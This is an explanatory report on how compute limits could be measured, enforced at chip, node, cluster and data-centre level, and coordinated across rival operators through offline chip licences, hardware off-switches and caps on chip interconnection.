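# Enforcing compute limits locally and coordinating them across competing operators

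## What a compute limit is and where it can be enforced

A compute limit is a cap on how much computation someone may use to train or run AI. Compute limits appeal to governments and researchers because the largest AI models need tens of thousands of specialised chips, and chips, unlike data or algorithms, are physical objects that nobody can copy for free. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) makes the usual case for such limits, which is that large training runs use enough electricity to be detected, sellers can withhold chips from a buyer, and the operations in a run can be counted.

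Capping one company with one building would be fairly simple. It is harder when three rival companies, each with its own data centres, must together stay under a single cap for the year. None will show the others its workloads, because workloads reveal what a company is building. Jobs can be physically refused only inside buildings that the companies themselves own. The cap applies to the companies' combined total, which cannot be measured from inside any one building. Each company also has a motive to undercount its own share and suspects the other two of doing the same.

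Most mechanisms for enforcing compute limits and coordinating them across competing operators have been proposed but not built. Cloud companies do cut off customers, some laws attach duties to large amounts of compute, and the United States controls the export of AI chips. But nobody has yet built a system that holds several competitors to a shared limit on their total compute.

### Measuring compute

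The basic unit of compute is the floating-point operation (FLOP), which is one multiplication or addition of two numbers. A FLOP count measures total work, while FLOP per second measures speed. The two look alike in print, and people often confuse them.

American export rules use another measure, total processing performance (TPP). It is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers in those operations. Multiplying by bit length corrects for chips processing short numbers faster than long ones. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, has a TPP of about 16,000. For a group of chips, the export regulations, as reproduced by CustomsMobile, add up the values of the individual chips. TPP measures a kind of speed, so it doesn't account for how long the chips run.

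Limits come in three kinds, depending on what they measure.

- **Total work.** The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk once its training has taken more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The number of chips and the length of the run make no difference, so somebody has to keep a running tally.
- **Speed of a cluster.** Executive Order 14110, which the US government issued in October 2023 and revoked in January 2025, required reports on clusters capable of more than 10²⁰ operations per second with networking above 100 gigabits per second. That is roughly 100,000 H100s working with 16-bit numbers. An inspector can check a limit of this kind when the cluster is built and again when it grows.
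- **Access given to a customer.** A US export rule in force since 19 November 2026, which Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) summarises, requires a licence for chips going to data centres that supply a lot of compute to companies from China and other arms-embargoed countries. The threshold, according to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), is 12 million TPP per customer company, at one data centre or across linked ones.

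None of these is strictly a ceiling, since crossing the line brings extra duties, a report or a licence application. But they show how differently the same amount of compute can count under different rules. *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (The Vanguard USA, 2026) estimates that twelve million TPP is about 750 H100s. With 16-bit numbers, those chips perform 7.5 × 10¹⁷ operations per second, so a customer running them at full speed would reach the European figure of 10²⁵ operations in about five months. Real training runs well below full speed, and at 40 percent it would take about a year. A cluster at the old American reporting line would take 28 hours at full speed. A limit on speed therefore doesn't cap the total, which grows for as long as the machines run, and an operator under a limit on the total can use it up at any speed.

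People also disagree about which operations should count. Ansari relays a list of loopholes in rules that assess each training run separately. A developer can train a large "teacher" model, never release it, and use it to produce a smaller model that falls below the threshold. A developer can also improve a finished model by using more compute each time someone runs it. A cap on everything an operator runs is less vulnerable to these loopholes, since it also counts the teacher's operations. But algorithms improve each year and get more capability from the same number of FLOP, so anyone who sets a cap to limit capability will have to keep revising it.

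### Chip, node, cluster and data centre

An AI chip (or accelerator) is a processor built to do huge numbers of simple calculations in parallel. Nvidia's H100, for example, has 80 billion transistors. A node is a server, usually containing several of these chips joined by very fast links. A cluster is a set of nodes networked to work on one job. A data centre is the building that houses the clusters, with their power supply, cooling and guards. A large training job is split across thousands of chips that work at the same time and exchange results, so no single chip holds the whole job.

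Each of these levels is a possible enforcement point, a place where a job can be refused, slowed or stopped. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, worked out what a company that rents out compute can know about its customers' jobs, partly from interviews with commercial providers. Their findings, together with Ansari's account of what chips can record about themselves, give this picture:

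| Enforcement point | What is visible there | What it can stop | Who controls it | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip | Its own operations, memory use, link traffic and power draw | Its own work, if the maker builds in a lock | The owner has the chip in hand; the maker controls the signed firmware | Which job its slice belongs to; what other chips are doing |
| Node | How busy its chips are; traffic among them | Any job on that server | The operator, with the customer's software running on top | The rest of a job that spans many servers |
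| Cluster | How many nodes work together; traffic between them; power draw | A job that asks for too many nodes | The operator, through its scheduling software and network | Work sent to another cluster; the code and data inside the job |
| Data centre | Customers, bills, hours of chip use, total power | A customer's whole account, or the power supply | The operator, under local law | Other sites and other operators; often what the job is for |

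The bottom row shows where enforcement happens today. Closing a customer's account is routine, and Heim and colleagues rate it "highly feasible". The records behind such a decision vary in reliability. A customer can fake a name and address, but the provider meters the chip-hours on the bill, so those are hard to fake. A customer can also reshape a job so that its network traffic or chip use looks like something else, though this would probably slow the job down. Cloud services are designed so that the provider doesn't see the code and data themselves.

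Operators may be able to tell what kind of job a customer is running without looking inside it. Researchers at MIT published technical records of more than 3,000 jobs run on AI chips, and classifiers trained on those records told AI workloads apart with 95 percent accuracy across ten model architectures. But Heim and colleagues point out that the researchers mostly generated the jobs themselves, on a few hardware set-ups, and that a 5 percent error rate may be far too high when each false alarm means reporting a customer to a regulator. According to Ansari, no one had systematically tested such classifiers against customers who try to fool them. Adding up compute is easier than recognising its purpose, which favours limits that depend only on the total.

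A developer can evade even a perfect meter that covers only one site by splitting the work across several. BLOOM, a language model released in 2022, took about 5.8 × 10²³ FLOP to train. Ansari cites a RAND analysis in which a developer hides a run of that size as 58 separate runs of 10²² FLOP, each too small to attract attention. Heim and colleagues want providers to standardise and pool their reports for this reason. That seems achievable among friendly providers under one government, but the three rivals from the opening would resist because they refuse to share those records.

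Compute limits could also be enforced on the chip itself. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes chips that could report how much computing they have done, where they are and which other chips they are connected to, or that could be made unable to run without a licence. These controls stay with the chip, so they also cover operators who don't rent from anyone. But even a chip that counts its own work perfectly needs outside information to determine whether the other 20,000 chips on the job, or the other two companies, have already used up the cap.

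### Deciding and enforcing

Network engineers ran into a related problem in the 1990s, when they wanted routers to reserve bandwidth for particular users. A router could easily check whether it had spare bandwidth, but not whether a given user was entitled to it at a given hour, because that depended on contracts and accounts the router had no record of. *A Framework for Policy-based Admission Control* (Yavatkar, Pendarakis and Guerin, 2000), better known as RFC 2753, proposed splitting the work in two. The memo is informational and sets no standard, but its vocabulary suits compute limits well.

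The *policy enforcement point* sits in the router and carries out decisions made by the *policy decision point*, which may run on a distant server. When a request arrives, the enforcement point composes a query stating who is asking and for how much. It may first check with a local decision point for rules that depend on local conditions. It then sends the query, with any local answer, to the main decision point, which returns a final decision that can override the local one. The enforcement point admits or refuses the request accordingly. It has to send the query even when the request carries no policy information, because otherwise a user could escape the rules by leaving that information out. The main decision point can change its decision later, while the traffic is flowing.

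*Admission control* means deciding, before work starts or continues, whether it fits within the limit. A cluster's scheduling software already does part of this when it checks whether, for example, 4,000 chips are free. A compute limit adds a policy check on whether the job would take the operator past its allowance. The policy authority, which might be a regulator, a treaty body or a group of states acting jointly, makes that decision.

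When one component decides the limit and another enforces it, designers must choose what happens if the link between them fails. If the enforcement point keeps admitting work, anyone who can cut the connection can evade the limit. If it stops all work, every network fault causes an outage, and whoever controls the connection can cause one deliberately. RFC 2753 requires some provision for lost contact and describes permissions that lapse unless someone renews them. An operating licence, a signed message that lets one chip do a stated amount of work, applies the same idea to compute.

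The memo also considers prepaid tokens. A user buys credit, and routers deduct from it as the user consumes service. When several networks draw on the same credit, they can overspend it even if each follows the rule. Suppose 10 units of a shared cap remain and three operators check the balance at the same moment. Each finds 10 units and starts a job that needs 8, so together they overspend by 14. Yavatkar and colleagues note that a database holding shared credit might need "some coordination and concurrency control", but they leave this outside their scope, as they do with communication between decision points generally. They expected each separately run network to have at least one decision point of its own. A cap shared by three rival operators would therefore depend on coordination between decision points, which the memo does not specify.

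A second gap matters more for compute than for bandwidth. The owner of a network normally wants its routers to enforce its rules, and the memo lets some nodes inside a network count as trusted. With a compute limit, the party under the limit owns the chip that enforces it, and may well want that chip to miscount.

### Signatures and attestation

Two cryptographic tools deal with part of this. The first is a digital signature, which uses a pair of keys. The signer keeps one key secret and publishes the other. The secret key produces a signature for a specific message, and anyone with the public key can check it. If someone alters a single digit of the message, the check fails. A chip that stores the policy authority's public key in permanent memory can therefore verify that a permission is genuine, even if it comes through an operator who wants to alter it. The second tool prevents the operator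 from reusing an old permission. The chip can generate a new random number each time and accept only a permission that includes it.

In attestation, a device signs a report on its identity, software or activity, and a verifier (whoever is checking the operator's claims) tests the signature. According to Ansari, citing RAND, the H100 already has the main components: a secret key fused into the chip at manufacture, a start-up process that accepts only firmware with a valid signature, and signed reports that an outside processor can check. Nvidia added these features so that cloud customers could trust rented machines, which is an easier problem than detecting false claims by a machine's owner. Ansari considers the current versions better suited to checking a single chip than to verifying a whole frontier training run.

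A valid signature shows that a message came from the holder of a certain key and wasn't changed on the way, but not that the message is true. An owner who extracts the key, or only tampers with the counter, can send false reports with valid signatures. Even accurate reports cover only the chips that send them, so they would not reveal a warehouse of undeclared chips.

### What exists, and against whom it would hold

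Policy papers tend to describe all these mechanisms in the present tense and with the same confidence. Ansari's article is useful mainly because it sorts them. It lists 20 hardware-level mechanisms (seven for monitoring, six for verification and seven for enforcement) and rates each on a four-step scale. Some appear at more than one step because they have an easy version and a hard version.

| Rating | Mechanisms |
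|---|---|
| Deployable now | Cloud usage and billing records; recognising AI workloads when customers cooperate; power monitoring; analysis of chip trade data; physical inspection; refusing cloud access; export controls; reporting of large training runs |
| Near term: engineering, but no basic research | Recognising workloads despite evasion; identity checks on customers; locating chips by software; chip registries; attestation with existing commercial hardware; limits on cluster size through outside infrastructure; controls on chipmaking supplies |
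| Requires research: plausible, no working prototype | Tamper-resistant counting of FLOP on the chip; attestation of whole workloads; cryptographic proof of how a model was trained; a sealed "guarantee processor" that checks the AI chip; attestation that withstands a state; off-switches in hardware; remote disabling; licences that the chip itself enforces |
| Speculative | Training that starts only with several parties' signatures; networking limits inside the chip; political acceptance of remote disabling |

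The ratings are one author's reading of the published literature, not the judgment of a panel of engineers, and secret work at chip companies or intelligence agencies could be further along. Ansari's text also rates some controls on chipmaking equipment as already deployable, while the summary table puts the whole category one step lower. That discrepancy seems too small to change the overall pattern. Nearly everything in the top row works through the data centre, the customs office or a visiting inspector, while nearly everything that would let a chip enforce a limit on its own owner is in the bottom two. Three rivals who wanted a joint cap tomorrow could meter their own sites and let inspectors in, but they could not buy chips that would stop them from exceeding it.

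They could not buy them soon, either. Ansari cites an estimate by Aarne and colleagues that leading chip firms would need 18 months to 4 years to develop such mechanisms, and that the new chips would take another 4 years to become widespread enough. If work started at the end of 2026, that would happen between the middle of 2032 and the end of 2034. Governments could insist on new features only while chip manufacturing stays concentrated in a few firms. Ansari compares the timeline with a guess that this concentration will last until about 2032 on a pessimistic view and 2036 on an optimistic one. Both dates are rough, but if the pessimistic one is right, the mechanisms would arrive too late.

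How secure the hardware must be depends on who attacks it, and Ansari distinguishes three kinds of adversary. Commercial firms that want to avoid costs or reporting will mostly look for flaws in logic, such as weak firmware protection, mistakes in the licence check or ways to disguise a workload. Known techniques such as signed firmware can handle much of that, at least in principle. Well-funded non-state groups operating where the authorities leave them alone can add selective physical attacks, such as reading a secret key from tiny variations in a chip's power use or disrupting the supply voltage during a licence check so that the check goes wrong. States can also open chips, probe the circuits and rewire them with a focused ion beam, but this is slow work on one chip at a time and scales badly to thousands. Ansari thinks the graver danger from states is a backdoor planted during design,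 packaging or manufacturing, which would reach every chip in a production run.

Ansari therefore argues that tamper-proof chips are the wrong standard. For firms and non-state groups, cheating only needs to cost more than complying. For states, the aim should be that tampering leaves traces an inspector can find by examining chips, cutting some open, or spotting discrepancies in the registry. The model is the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors account for nuclear material but cannot physically prevent a state from diverting it.

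I-proof hardware may be unattainable, so the argument is attractive, but it gives something up.

Inspectors find evidence of tampering after the fact, when a state may already have finished a forbidden training run and have the resulting model. A cap that relies on tamper evidence therefore deters violations only if inspections are frequent enough to catch a run in progress, or if the penalty is heavy enough to outweigh the benefit of completing a run before an inspection. Backdoors are also hard to detect this way, because when every chip in a batch carries the same alteration, an inspector has no unaltered chip to compare them with unless the original design is available.

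## Operating licences checked by each chip

Under offline licensing, a chip stops when its operating licence expires and stays idle until someone renews it. This takes effect earlier than inspections, which tend to find forbidden training runs late. The chip only has to check a signed file, so it needs no live connection to the issuer.

Two American research organisations put the idea forward in January 2024. Gabriel Kulp and colleagues at RAND described it as one of several hardware mechanisms that might support export controls. Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, proposed a security module in *Secure, Governable Chips*. The module would block an AI chip unless it had up-to-date firmware and, where the rules required one, a valid licence. Firmware is the low-level software that starts a chip and controls its basic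 functions.

Both reports were broad surveys. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design* (Petrie, 2024) worked out the simplest version in detail. The design, which remains a proposal, needs no new hardware, so Petrie thought a manufacturer could deliver it within a year as a firmware update, even to chips already sold.

### From start-up to halt

A licence in this design is a small file with three entries: a number of clock cycles, the identity number of one chip, and the licence's own number. A clock cycle is one tick of the signal that paces a chip's circuits. The regulator signs the file with its secret key, and the chip's firmware contains the matching public key. The chip then works through these steps:

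1. At start-up, the chip confirms that its firmware carries the manufacturer's signature.
2. It looks in its permanent memory for a licence that passes four tests. The device number must be its own, the licence number must be higher than any it has used before, the allowance must be a sensible figure (not a negative one, for instance), and the regulator's signature must be valid.
3. If no licence passes, the chip reports that it needs one and does no computing.
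4. If a licence passes, the chip records the licence number as used and then adds the allowance to a meter.
5. The meter counts down as the chip runs. At zero the chip halts and goes back to step 2.

Because licence numbers only go up, the chip only has to remember the highest one. In step 4, the chip makes the record before topping up the meter because, in the reverse order, a power cut between the two actions could leave a used licence looking unused.

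Whatever remains on the meter disappears when the chip loses power, so an operator who restarts a chip two days into a week's licence loses the other five days. Keeping the remainder would require memory that the chip can rewrite but its owner cannot, which is harder to provide than memory that only counts upwards. Petrie suggests storing several licences on each chip to avoid interrupting work needlessly.

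The paper's example licence allows 10¹⁵ clock cycles. At an assumed 1.7 billion cycles per second (1.7 GHz), it lasts about 588,000 seconds, or 6.8 days. An H100 performs roughly 10¹⁵ operations per second with 16-bit numbers, so one licence covers at most 5.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP. Reaching the European Union's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP would take at least 17,000 licences, and more if chips use up cycles waiting for data.

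Petrie chose to meter clock cycles because every AI chip can count them, they closely track how long a chip is in use, and the aim was only to switch chips on or off. Most chips probably also have several clocks, and comparing their readings could expose a false count. RAND researchers had considered other meters, which O'Gara and colleagues list as energy, uses of the arithmetic units, data moved to memory, and traffic between chips. Some of these would identify large training jobs better than time does. The H100 already has counters for several of them, but Ansari considers these counters the weakest basis for enforcement because they were built for debugging and firmware can access them.

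### How long a licence should last

A regulator stops a chip by issuing no more licences for it. It cannot recall a licence the operator already holds, so the length of the licence determines how quickly a refusal takes effect. The table below shows this delay for H100s running at 1.7 GHz and at full speed. The last column assumes that the operator has just started one licence on each chip and has three more in storage.

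| Licence lasts | Clock cycles | Licences per chip over five years | Most that 100,000 chips can do on one licence each | Longest wait before the chips stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 1.5 × 10¹⁴ | 1,825 | 8.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 4 days |
| 6.8 days | 10¹⁵ | 268 | 5.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 27 days |
| 30 days | 4.4 × 10¹⁵ | 61 | 2.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 120 days |

On one week's licences, a cluster of 100,000 H100s could perform nearly six times the computation that triggers the EU's presumption of systemic risk. The right licence length therefore depends on the size of the cluster. A regulator might reasonably give a university monthly licences and a frontier laboratory daily ones.

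Short licences take more work to administer. A computer can sign a file in almost no time, but someone also has to collect the device numbers, check that the applicant still has the chips, and get the new files into data centres that may have no outside connection. Petrie expects operators to automate most of this, and notes that for isolated sites an email listing the device numbers would be enough. O'Gara and colleagues still treat the size of the allowance as an open question.

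Stockpiling weakens short licences. An operator that expects to be refused new licences can save the ones it has instead of using them, and with three spares even the one-day licence takes four days to run out. Petrie proposes that, before issuing new licences, the regulator demand a signed report from each chip showing that it has used its earlier ones.

The regulator may also have to issue longer licences than it would like, because a chip has limited permanent memory for recording used ones. The safest place for this record is in eFuses, tiny fuses that a chip can blow but never reset. Petrie guesses that existing chips have tens or hundreds of them to spare. If each licence uses one fuse, each must run for at least 18 days for 100 spare fuses to last five years, or about 37 days if there are only 50. The alternative is to tie each licence to a fresh random number from the chip, which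 needs no permanent record but requires the operator to exchange messages with the regulator at every start-up and renewal.

### What the design has to protect

Most of the design's security comes from features that chips need for other reasons. Petrie rates their importance as follows:

| Protection | What it is for | Importance |
|---|---|---|
| Verified firmware | The chip runs only software that the manufacturer has signed, including the licence check | High |
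| Rollback protection | The chip cannot return to an older, genuine version that has no licence check | High |
| Secure permanent memory | The owner cannot erase the record of used licences | High, unless the chip asks for new permission at each start-up |
| Unique device identity | A licence works on one chip only | High, as part of secure memory |
| Attestation | The regulator can confirm the firmware version and the use of earlier licences | Medium |
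| Redundant meters | The chip can compare several readings and cancel its allowance if they disagree | Medium |
| Tamper evidence or tamper proofing | An inspector can see interference, or the chip destroys itself | Medium |
| Guarded signing keys | Only the regulator can issue licences, and only the manufacturer can issue firmware | Not in the ranking, but "very important" for the regulator's key |

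Of the two signing keys in the last row, the regulator's can only sign licences, while the manufacturer's can sign firmware that accepts a different regulator's licences or doesn't check for licences at all. Petrie wants to keep manufacturers out of licensing decisions because they have a commercial interest in the outcome, but the design still depends on the manufacturer to keep its key safe and to sign firmware that checks licences properly. It also depends on careful testing, because a chip that hasn't been updated past a flawed release can keep running it indefinitely.

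Petrie concludes that the H100 appears to have all the features rated high. Nvidia says in its product brief for one version of the chip that a security device checks the firmware before the processor starts and provides rollback protection. Petrie reasons that this protection requires secure permanent memory, because the device has to remember the oldest firmware version it may accept. The public documents don't show how much of that memory is free to record licences, and the passage Petrie quotes doesn't make clear whether the memory is in the AI chip itself or in a separate component next to it. Nvidia has not published the details of the chip's architecture, so Petrie could only guess that the work would take three months for a proof of concept and six for a sturdier version.

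Petrie acknowledges that even a good version of this licensing scheme would remain open to physical attack. The hope is that such attacks need expensive equipment and are hard to repeat reliably on thousands of chips. Those obstacles are a reasonable defence against a smuggler but a weak one against a government with its own chip laboratories.

### Chip time and total compute

Each test in this design covers one chip and one licence file. The meter shows that a chip ran, but not what it ran. A regulator can ask applicants to state their purpose, but a chip licensed for weather forecasting can still be used to train a language model. If an operator joins 20,000 licensed chips into one cluster, each chip passes its tests as it would alone.

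Unlike a chip, the issuer has a record of every licence it has signed. Suppose three rival companies, all using H100s, agree to share a cap of 10²⁶ FLOP for the year. One issuer could sign 170,000 licences of 10¹⁵ cycles each, divide them among the companies in the agreed shares, and then sign no more. No company would have to reveal its workloads. Because a single issuer would track the total, the companies couldn't exceed the cap as users of prepaid tokens could.

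This would be a crude cap. If the companies' chips ran at 40 percent of full speed, the companies would get only 40 percent of the compute they had agreed on. The issuer would also need a different conversion rate for each chip model, since newer chips do more work per cycle. But the scheme would hold several operators to one total with a fairly simple mechanism, provided they could agree on an issuer and all their chips checked for licences.

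The second condition is hard to meet for chips already in use. Petrie suggests that the United States could order owners to install the new firmware, or make the update a condition of the warranty or of easier approval for future purchases. These measures would work on companies that want to keep buying from Nvidia, but would do little about smuggled chips whose owners never update them. Manufacturers could install the firmware on new chips at the factory, so coverage would improve as operators replaced their old ones.

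### The power to withhold a licence

An export authority can block the next shipment of chips, but a licence issuer can also idle chips that a foreign company has already installed, just by not renewing their licences. Ansari regards this as the main objection to remote disablement, and calls the authority to do it "a single point of geopolitical leverage" that many states would find unacceptable. A government with the power to stop dangerous training runs could use it just as easily in a dispute over tariffs.

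A licensing scheme could slow unlicensed chips down instead of stopping them. In the RAND version, as Ansari reports, a chip drops to 1 percent of its performance when its licence expires. Intel already does something similar with its On Demand programme, which requires customers to buy licences to unlock certain functions of its processors. O'Gara and colleagues add that a chip could restrict one capability, such as memory transfers, without limiting the others.

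A country whose data centres dropped to 1 percent of their licensed speed would effectively lose its AI industry, although its engineers could still test and maintain the machines. Yet 75,000 unlicensed H100s running at 1 percent would have the raw speed of 750 licensed ones, roughly the amount that now triggers the American licence requirement for data centres serving Chinese customers. Raising the 1 percent floor would reassure buyers but weaken enforcement of the limit.

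Another reply is to have several issuers approve each licence. Petrie suggests that a licence might need signatures from several regulators, or from two thirds of an approved group. This guards well against a stolen key or a corrupt regulator that issues licences improperly, but it doesn't prevent a shutdown and may make one easier, because the chips stop whenever the required signatures don't arrive. With nine regulators and a quorum of six, any four could shut down an operator by declining to sign. A state that fears being cut off would want the opposite arrangement, in which chips keep running unless a quorum votes to stop them. Ansari notes that people have outlined this arrangement but nobody has designed it in detail.

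Buyers could also ask for long licences or a large reserve of them. A country with a year's licences in storage would have a year to negotiate or find other chips. But the regulator could not stop the country's chips during that year, which removes most of the reason for having licences. This seems the most serious difficulty with the idea, since no technical improvement can make a licence both quick to expire and safe to depend on.

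### Off-switches, prototypes and legislation

By 2025 some researchers had begun to present the power to withhold licences as the main benefit of licensing chips. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), by Ananthi Al Ramiah and colleagues, describes offline licensing as a pause button that would let governments or international bodies halt large AI projects after the hardware was in place. A central authority would control renewals, and chips would check in periodically, either online or by having a person bring the licence on physical media.

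A pause button must survive determined attempts to disable it, but a single successful physical attack can defeat a check in firmware. In *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, Petrie (2025) therefore moved the check into the circuits and repeated it in thousands of small security blocks scattered across the chip. Each block controls a simple but necessary operation, such as addition or the routing of data, and performs it only while it has an allowance. The allowance starts at zero whenever the chip powers on. To raise it, each block sends out its own random number and checks the licence that comes back. An attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the logic around them.

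Each block needs about 9,000 logic gates, or under 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would take up only about 0.5 percent of an H100. Petrie would also vary the blocks so that one mathematical breakthrough couldn't defeat them all. One variant uses no cryptography. The issuer and the block share 10,000 secret bits, and each licence must supply 50 of them, which the block picks at random. After 100 licences, an eavesdropper might know half the bits but would still have to guess about 25 of any 50. That would take around 34 million attempts, or about a year if the block accepts one per second.

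Messages are a bigger practical problem than transistors. Each random number is 16 bytes long, so a chip with 10,000 blocks has to send out 160 kilobytes at each renewal. Petrie's estimate of about 10 kilobytes fits a chip with only several hundred blocks. Either amount could worry the owner of an isolated data centre, who would have to let data out regularly without being sure what it contained. A faulty block could also stop legitimate work, and if someone destroyed every copy of the issuer's keys, all the chips would be permanently disabled. To guard against the loss of keys, Petrie proposes keeping encrypted backups in several places. Ansari adds that the blocks are physically vulnerable because they are spread over the whole chip with no sealed enclosure around them.

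Petrie has proposed this design but not built it, and estimated that a proof of concept in firmware would take three months. More than a year later, in April 2026, Ansari found no working prototypes of such mechanisms. The delay is weak evidence against the estimate, because chips such as the H100 start only with firmware that the manufacturer has approved. Outside researchers can write a licence check, but they need Nvidia's cooperation to run it on an Nvidia chip.

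Several proposals therefore try to give manufacturers a reason to cooperate. A January 2024 CNAS report suggested that the US government promise chip firms access to certain export markets if they built in specified security features. That December, CNAS (2024) recommended exempting chips with such features from new export restrictions. rebuilding.tech's policy memo *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* includes offline licensing among the features that the government might require, with later deadlines for those that need years of research. These offers would be worth most to a company that wants to sell in restricted markets, but less if buyers there refused chips that a foreign government could turn off.

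According to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*, Nvidia had long resisted tighter export controls, but late in 2026 it said it would require certain cloud providers outside the United States to use its location-tracking technology. Tracking can reveal that a chip has gone missing, but it doesn't stop the chip from running.

American legislation has taken a similar course. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed the Chip Security Act, a bill against chip smuggling, by 42 votes to 0 in March 2026. According to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과* (2026), the bill would not require companies to build in remote shut-off and would accept some of their existing security practices as sufficient. Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling* adds that the bill requires the Commerce Department to study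 further safeguards against misuse and theft. That study might later lead to licensing. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reported in early December 2026 that congressional leaders had agreed to attach the bill, with few changes, to the annual defence legislation. Congress had not yet passed that package.

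## Limits on how many chips may be joined

Since licences don't limit how many chips work together, regulators who worry mainly about the largest training runs could restrict the connections between chips rather than the chips themselves. A chip that can't exchange data quickly with thousands of others is of little use for training a frontier model, but it can still run a finished model or do smaller scientific calculations.

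### Why training needs fast links

Training adjusts the billions of numbers, called parameters, that determine how a model behaves. *Wafer-scale Computing* (2023), a survey of very large processors, describes two common ways to divide this work among chips. In data parallelism, each group of chips holds a copy of the model and works through different training data. In model parallelism, each chip holds part of the model and passes its results to the chips holding other parts. Either way, the chips usually have to pool their partial results and send the updated parameters to every chip repeatedly.

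If a model has 100 billion parameters and each correction takes up two bytes, one full set of corrections is 200 gigabytes. A link of 400 gigabits per second, which is ordinary in a modern data centre, carries that in four seconds, while an internet connection of 100 megabits per second takes almost four and a half hours. Training repeats the exchange many thousands of times, so chips on the slow connection would spend nearly all their time waiting. Even the fastest links limit training speed. According to the survey, raising the speed of Nvidia's chip-to-chip links from 900 gigabytes to 2 terabytes per second would cut theoretical training time by 36.9 percent.

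Running a finished model, known as inference, sends much less traffic over the outside links, because users send in text and get text back. A group of chips that wrote 100,000 words a second would send out about 0.6 megabytes a second, at six bytes per word. At that rate, a single set of corrections would take nearly four days to send. A bandwidth limit can therefore leave plenty of capacity for answering users while making it very slow to train one model across several groups.

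American export officials added a data-centre criterion to their controls because advanced training depends on clustering many chips efficiently, according to *Where the Chips Fall*, an account of the controls from 2022 to 2024 by the Washington think tank CSIS.

### Fixed sets and adjustable caps

*Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms* (2024), a RAND working paper by Kulp and colleagues, proposes such a limit, called the fixed set. Chips would communicate at full speed only within a fixed group, with capped bandwidth to anything outside it. A buyer who owned hundreds of these groups still could not combine them into one efficient training cluster.

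O'Gara and colleagues describe how a group of chips might enforce this limit on itself. Each chip is authorised to connect only with the others in its group, and a secure component called a root of trust verifies those connections. The chips test for unauthorised changes and stop working if someone alters their firmware or attaches another chip. The authorisation doesn't need renewing, so a foreign buyer wouldn't face the risk of a later shutdown that makes licences so unattractive. The buyer would still have to trust the manufacturer not to have hidden other controls in the chips.

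O'Gara and colleagues also describe an adjustable cap. Each chip has a cryptographic identity, checks the identity of any chip it exchanges data with, and connects to only a limited number of others. A trusted party, such as a regulator, can raise or lower that number, and the chips periodically check for changes. A university could get permission for a larger cluster without buying new hardware. But the regulator could also break up a cluster already in use, which raises the same political problem as licences.

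Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, give 128 chips as an example of group size, since a group must be large enough to run big models efficiently. They want training across groups to take about 100 times as long as it would on a fast network, so a three-month run would take 25 years. They would also set each group's limits according to its declared work. For instance, chips generating long answers need very little outgoing bandwidth.

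A group of 128 H100s running at 40 percent of full speed performs about 5 × 10¹⁶ operations per second and reaches 10²⁴ FLOP in seven and a half months. It would need about 62 years to reach 10²⁶, the level at which the revoked American executive order required developers to report a training run. Fixed sets of this size could therefore block a frontier run but would not help enforce a ban at 10²⁴. Smaller sets would help enforce the lower limit but make large models slower and more expensive to run.

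### In the chip or in the building

Fixed sets remain a proposal, and people disagree about whether to put the limit in the chips, in the building's cables and switches, or in the software that manages the cluster. The table draws on O'Gara and colleagues and on *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*.

| | Building's cables and switches | Management software | Chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to introduce | Possibly under a year | Short, if operators cooperate | Probably several years |
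| Robustness | Depends on continuing inspection | Doubtful against an unwilling operator | Better, if the maker secures it well |
| Cost to ordinary users | Inspectors on site; slower networks for anyone sharing the equipment | Small, but tools differ between suppliers | Large scientific jobs need special hardware or permission |

Limits set by a data centre's cabling can be introduced quickly, because the operator only has to separate the groups of chips and connect them with slow cables. But the operator can put the fast cables back after the inspector leaves, so inspectors would need cameras, repeated cabling checks, or sealed enclosures around each group. These measures may be acceptable in a few large data centres but would be expensive in thousands of small ones.

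Chips are harder to alter, but a chip or switch may be able to detect only the devices connected directly to it, not the size of the whole cluster. O'Gara and colleagues suggest encrypting all traffic between chips, so that whoever issues the keys decides which chips can work together. The H100 can encrypt traffic to a server's main processor but would probably need extra circuits to encrypt its fast links to other chips. In 2025 O'Gara and colleagues thought later chips might include such circuits anyway, because cloud customers want to protect their models from theft.

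Hardware failures complicate the use of fixed sets of chips. Meta recorded 419 hardware failures in 54 days while training Llama 3.1-405B on 16,384 H100s, or about one for every 50,000 hours of chip use. At that rate, a group of 128 chips would have a failure every 16 days. The owner needs a way to replace parts that doesn't let anyone enlarge the group, and O'Gara and colleagues list how to do this as an open question. They also note that an attacker may only have to compromise the few devices that link two groups, whereas defeating a licence scheme means beating the check on every chip.

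Scientists who simulate the climate or the behaviour of molecules also join many chips, and a limit on connections would slow their work. If the building's cables set the limit, an inspector could allow faster ones for an approved project, but a laboratory that had bought fixed sets of chips would have to buy different machines. rebuilding.tech avoids part of this problem by proposing fixed sets and bandwidth limits as conditions on exports, so laboratories in the exporting country wouldn't have to accept them.

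### A registration size of 16 chips

Governments could also leave connections between chips unrestricted and require owners to register any cluster above a certain size. This is much easier to introduce because it needs no hardware changes. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), sets the lowest threshold of any detailed proposal. It would require any cluster with more capacity than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, to be in a declared and monitored site. The American reporting threshold for clusters, since revoked, was about 6,300 times higher.

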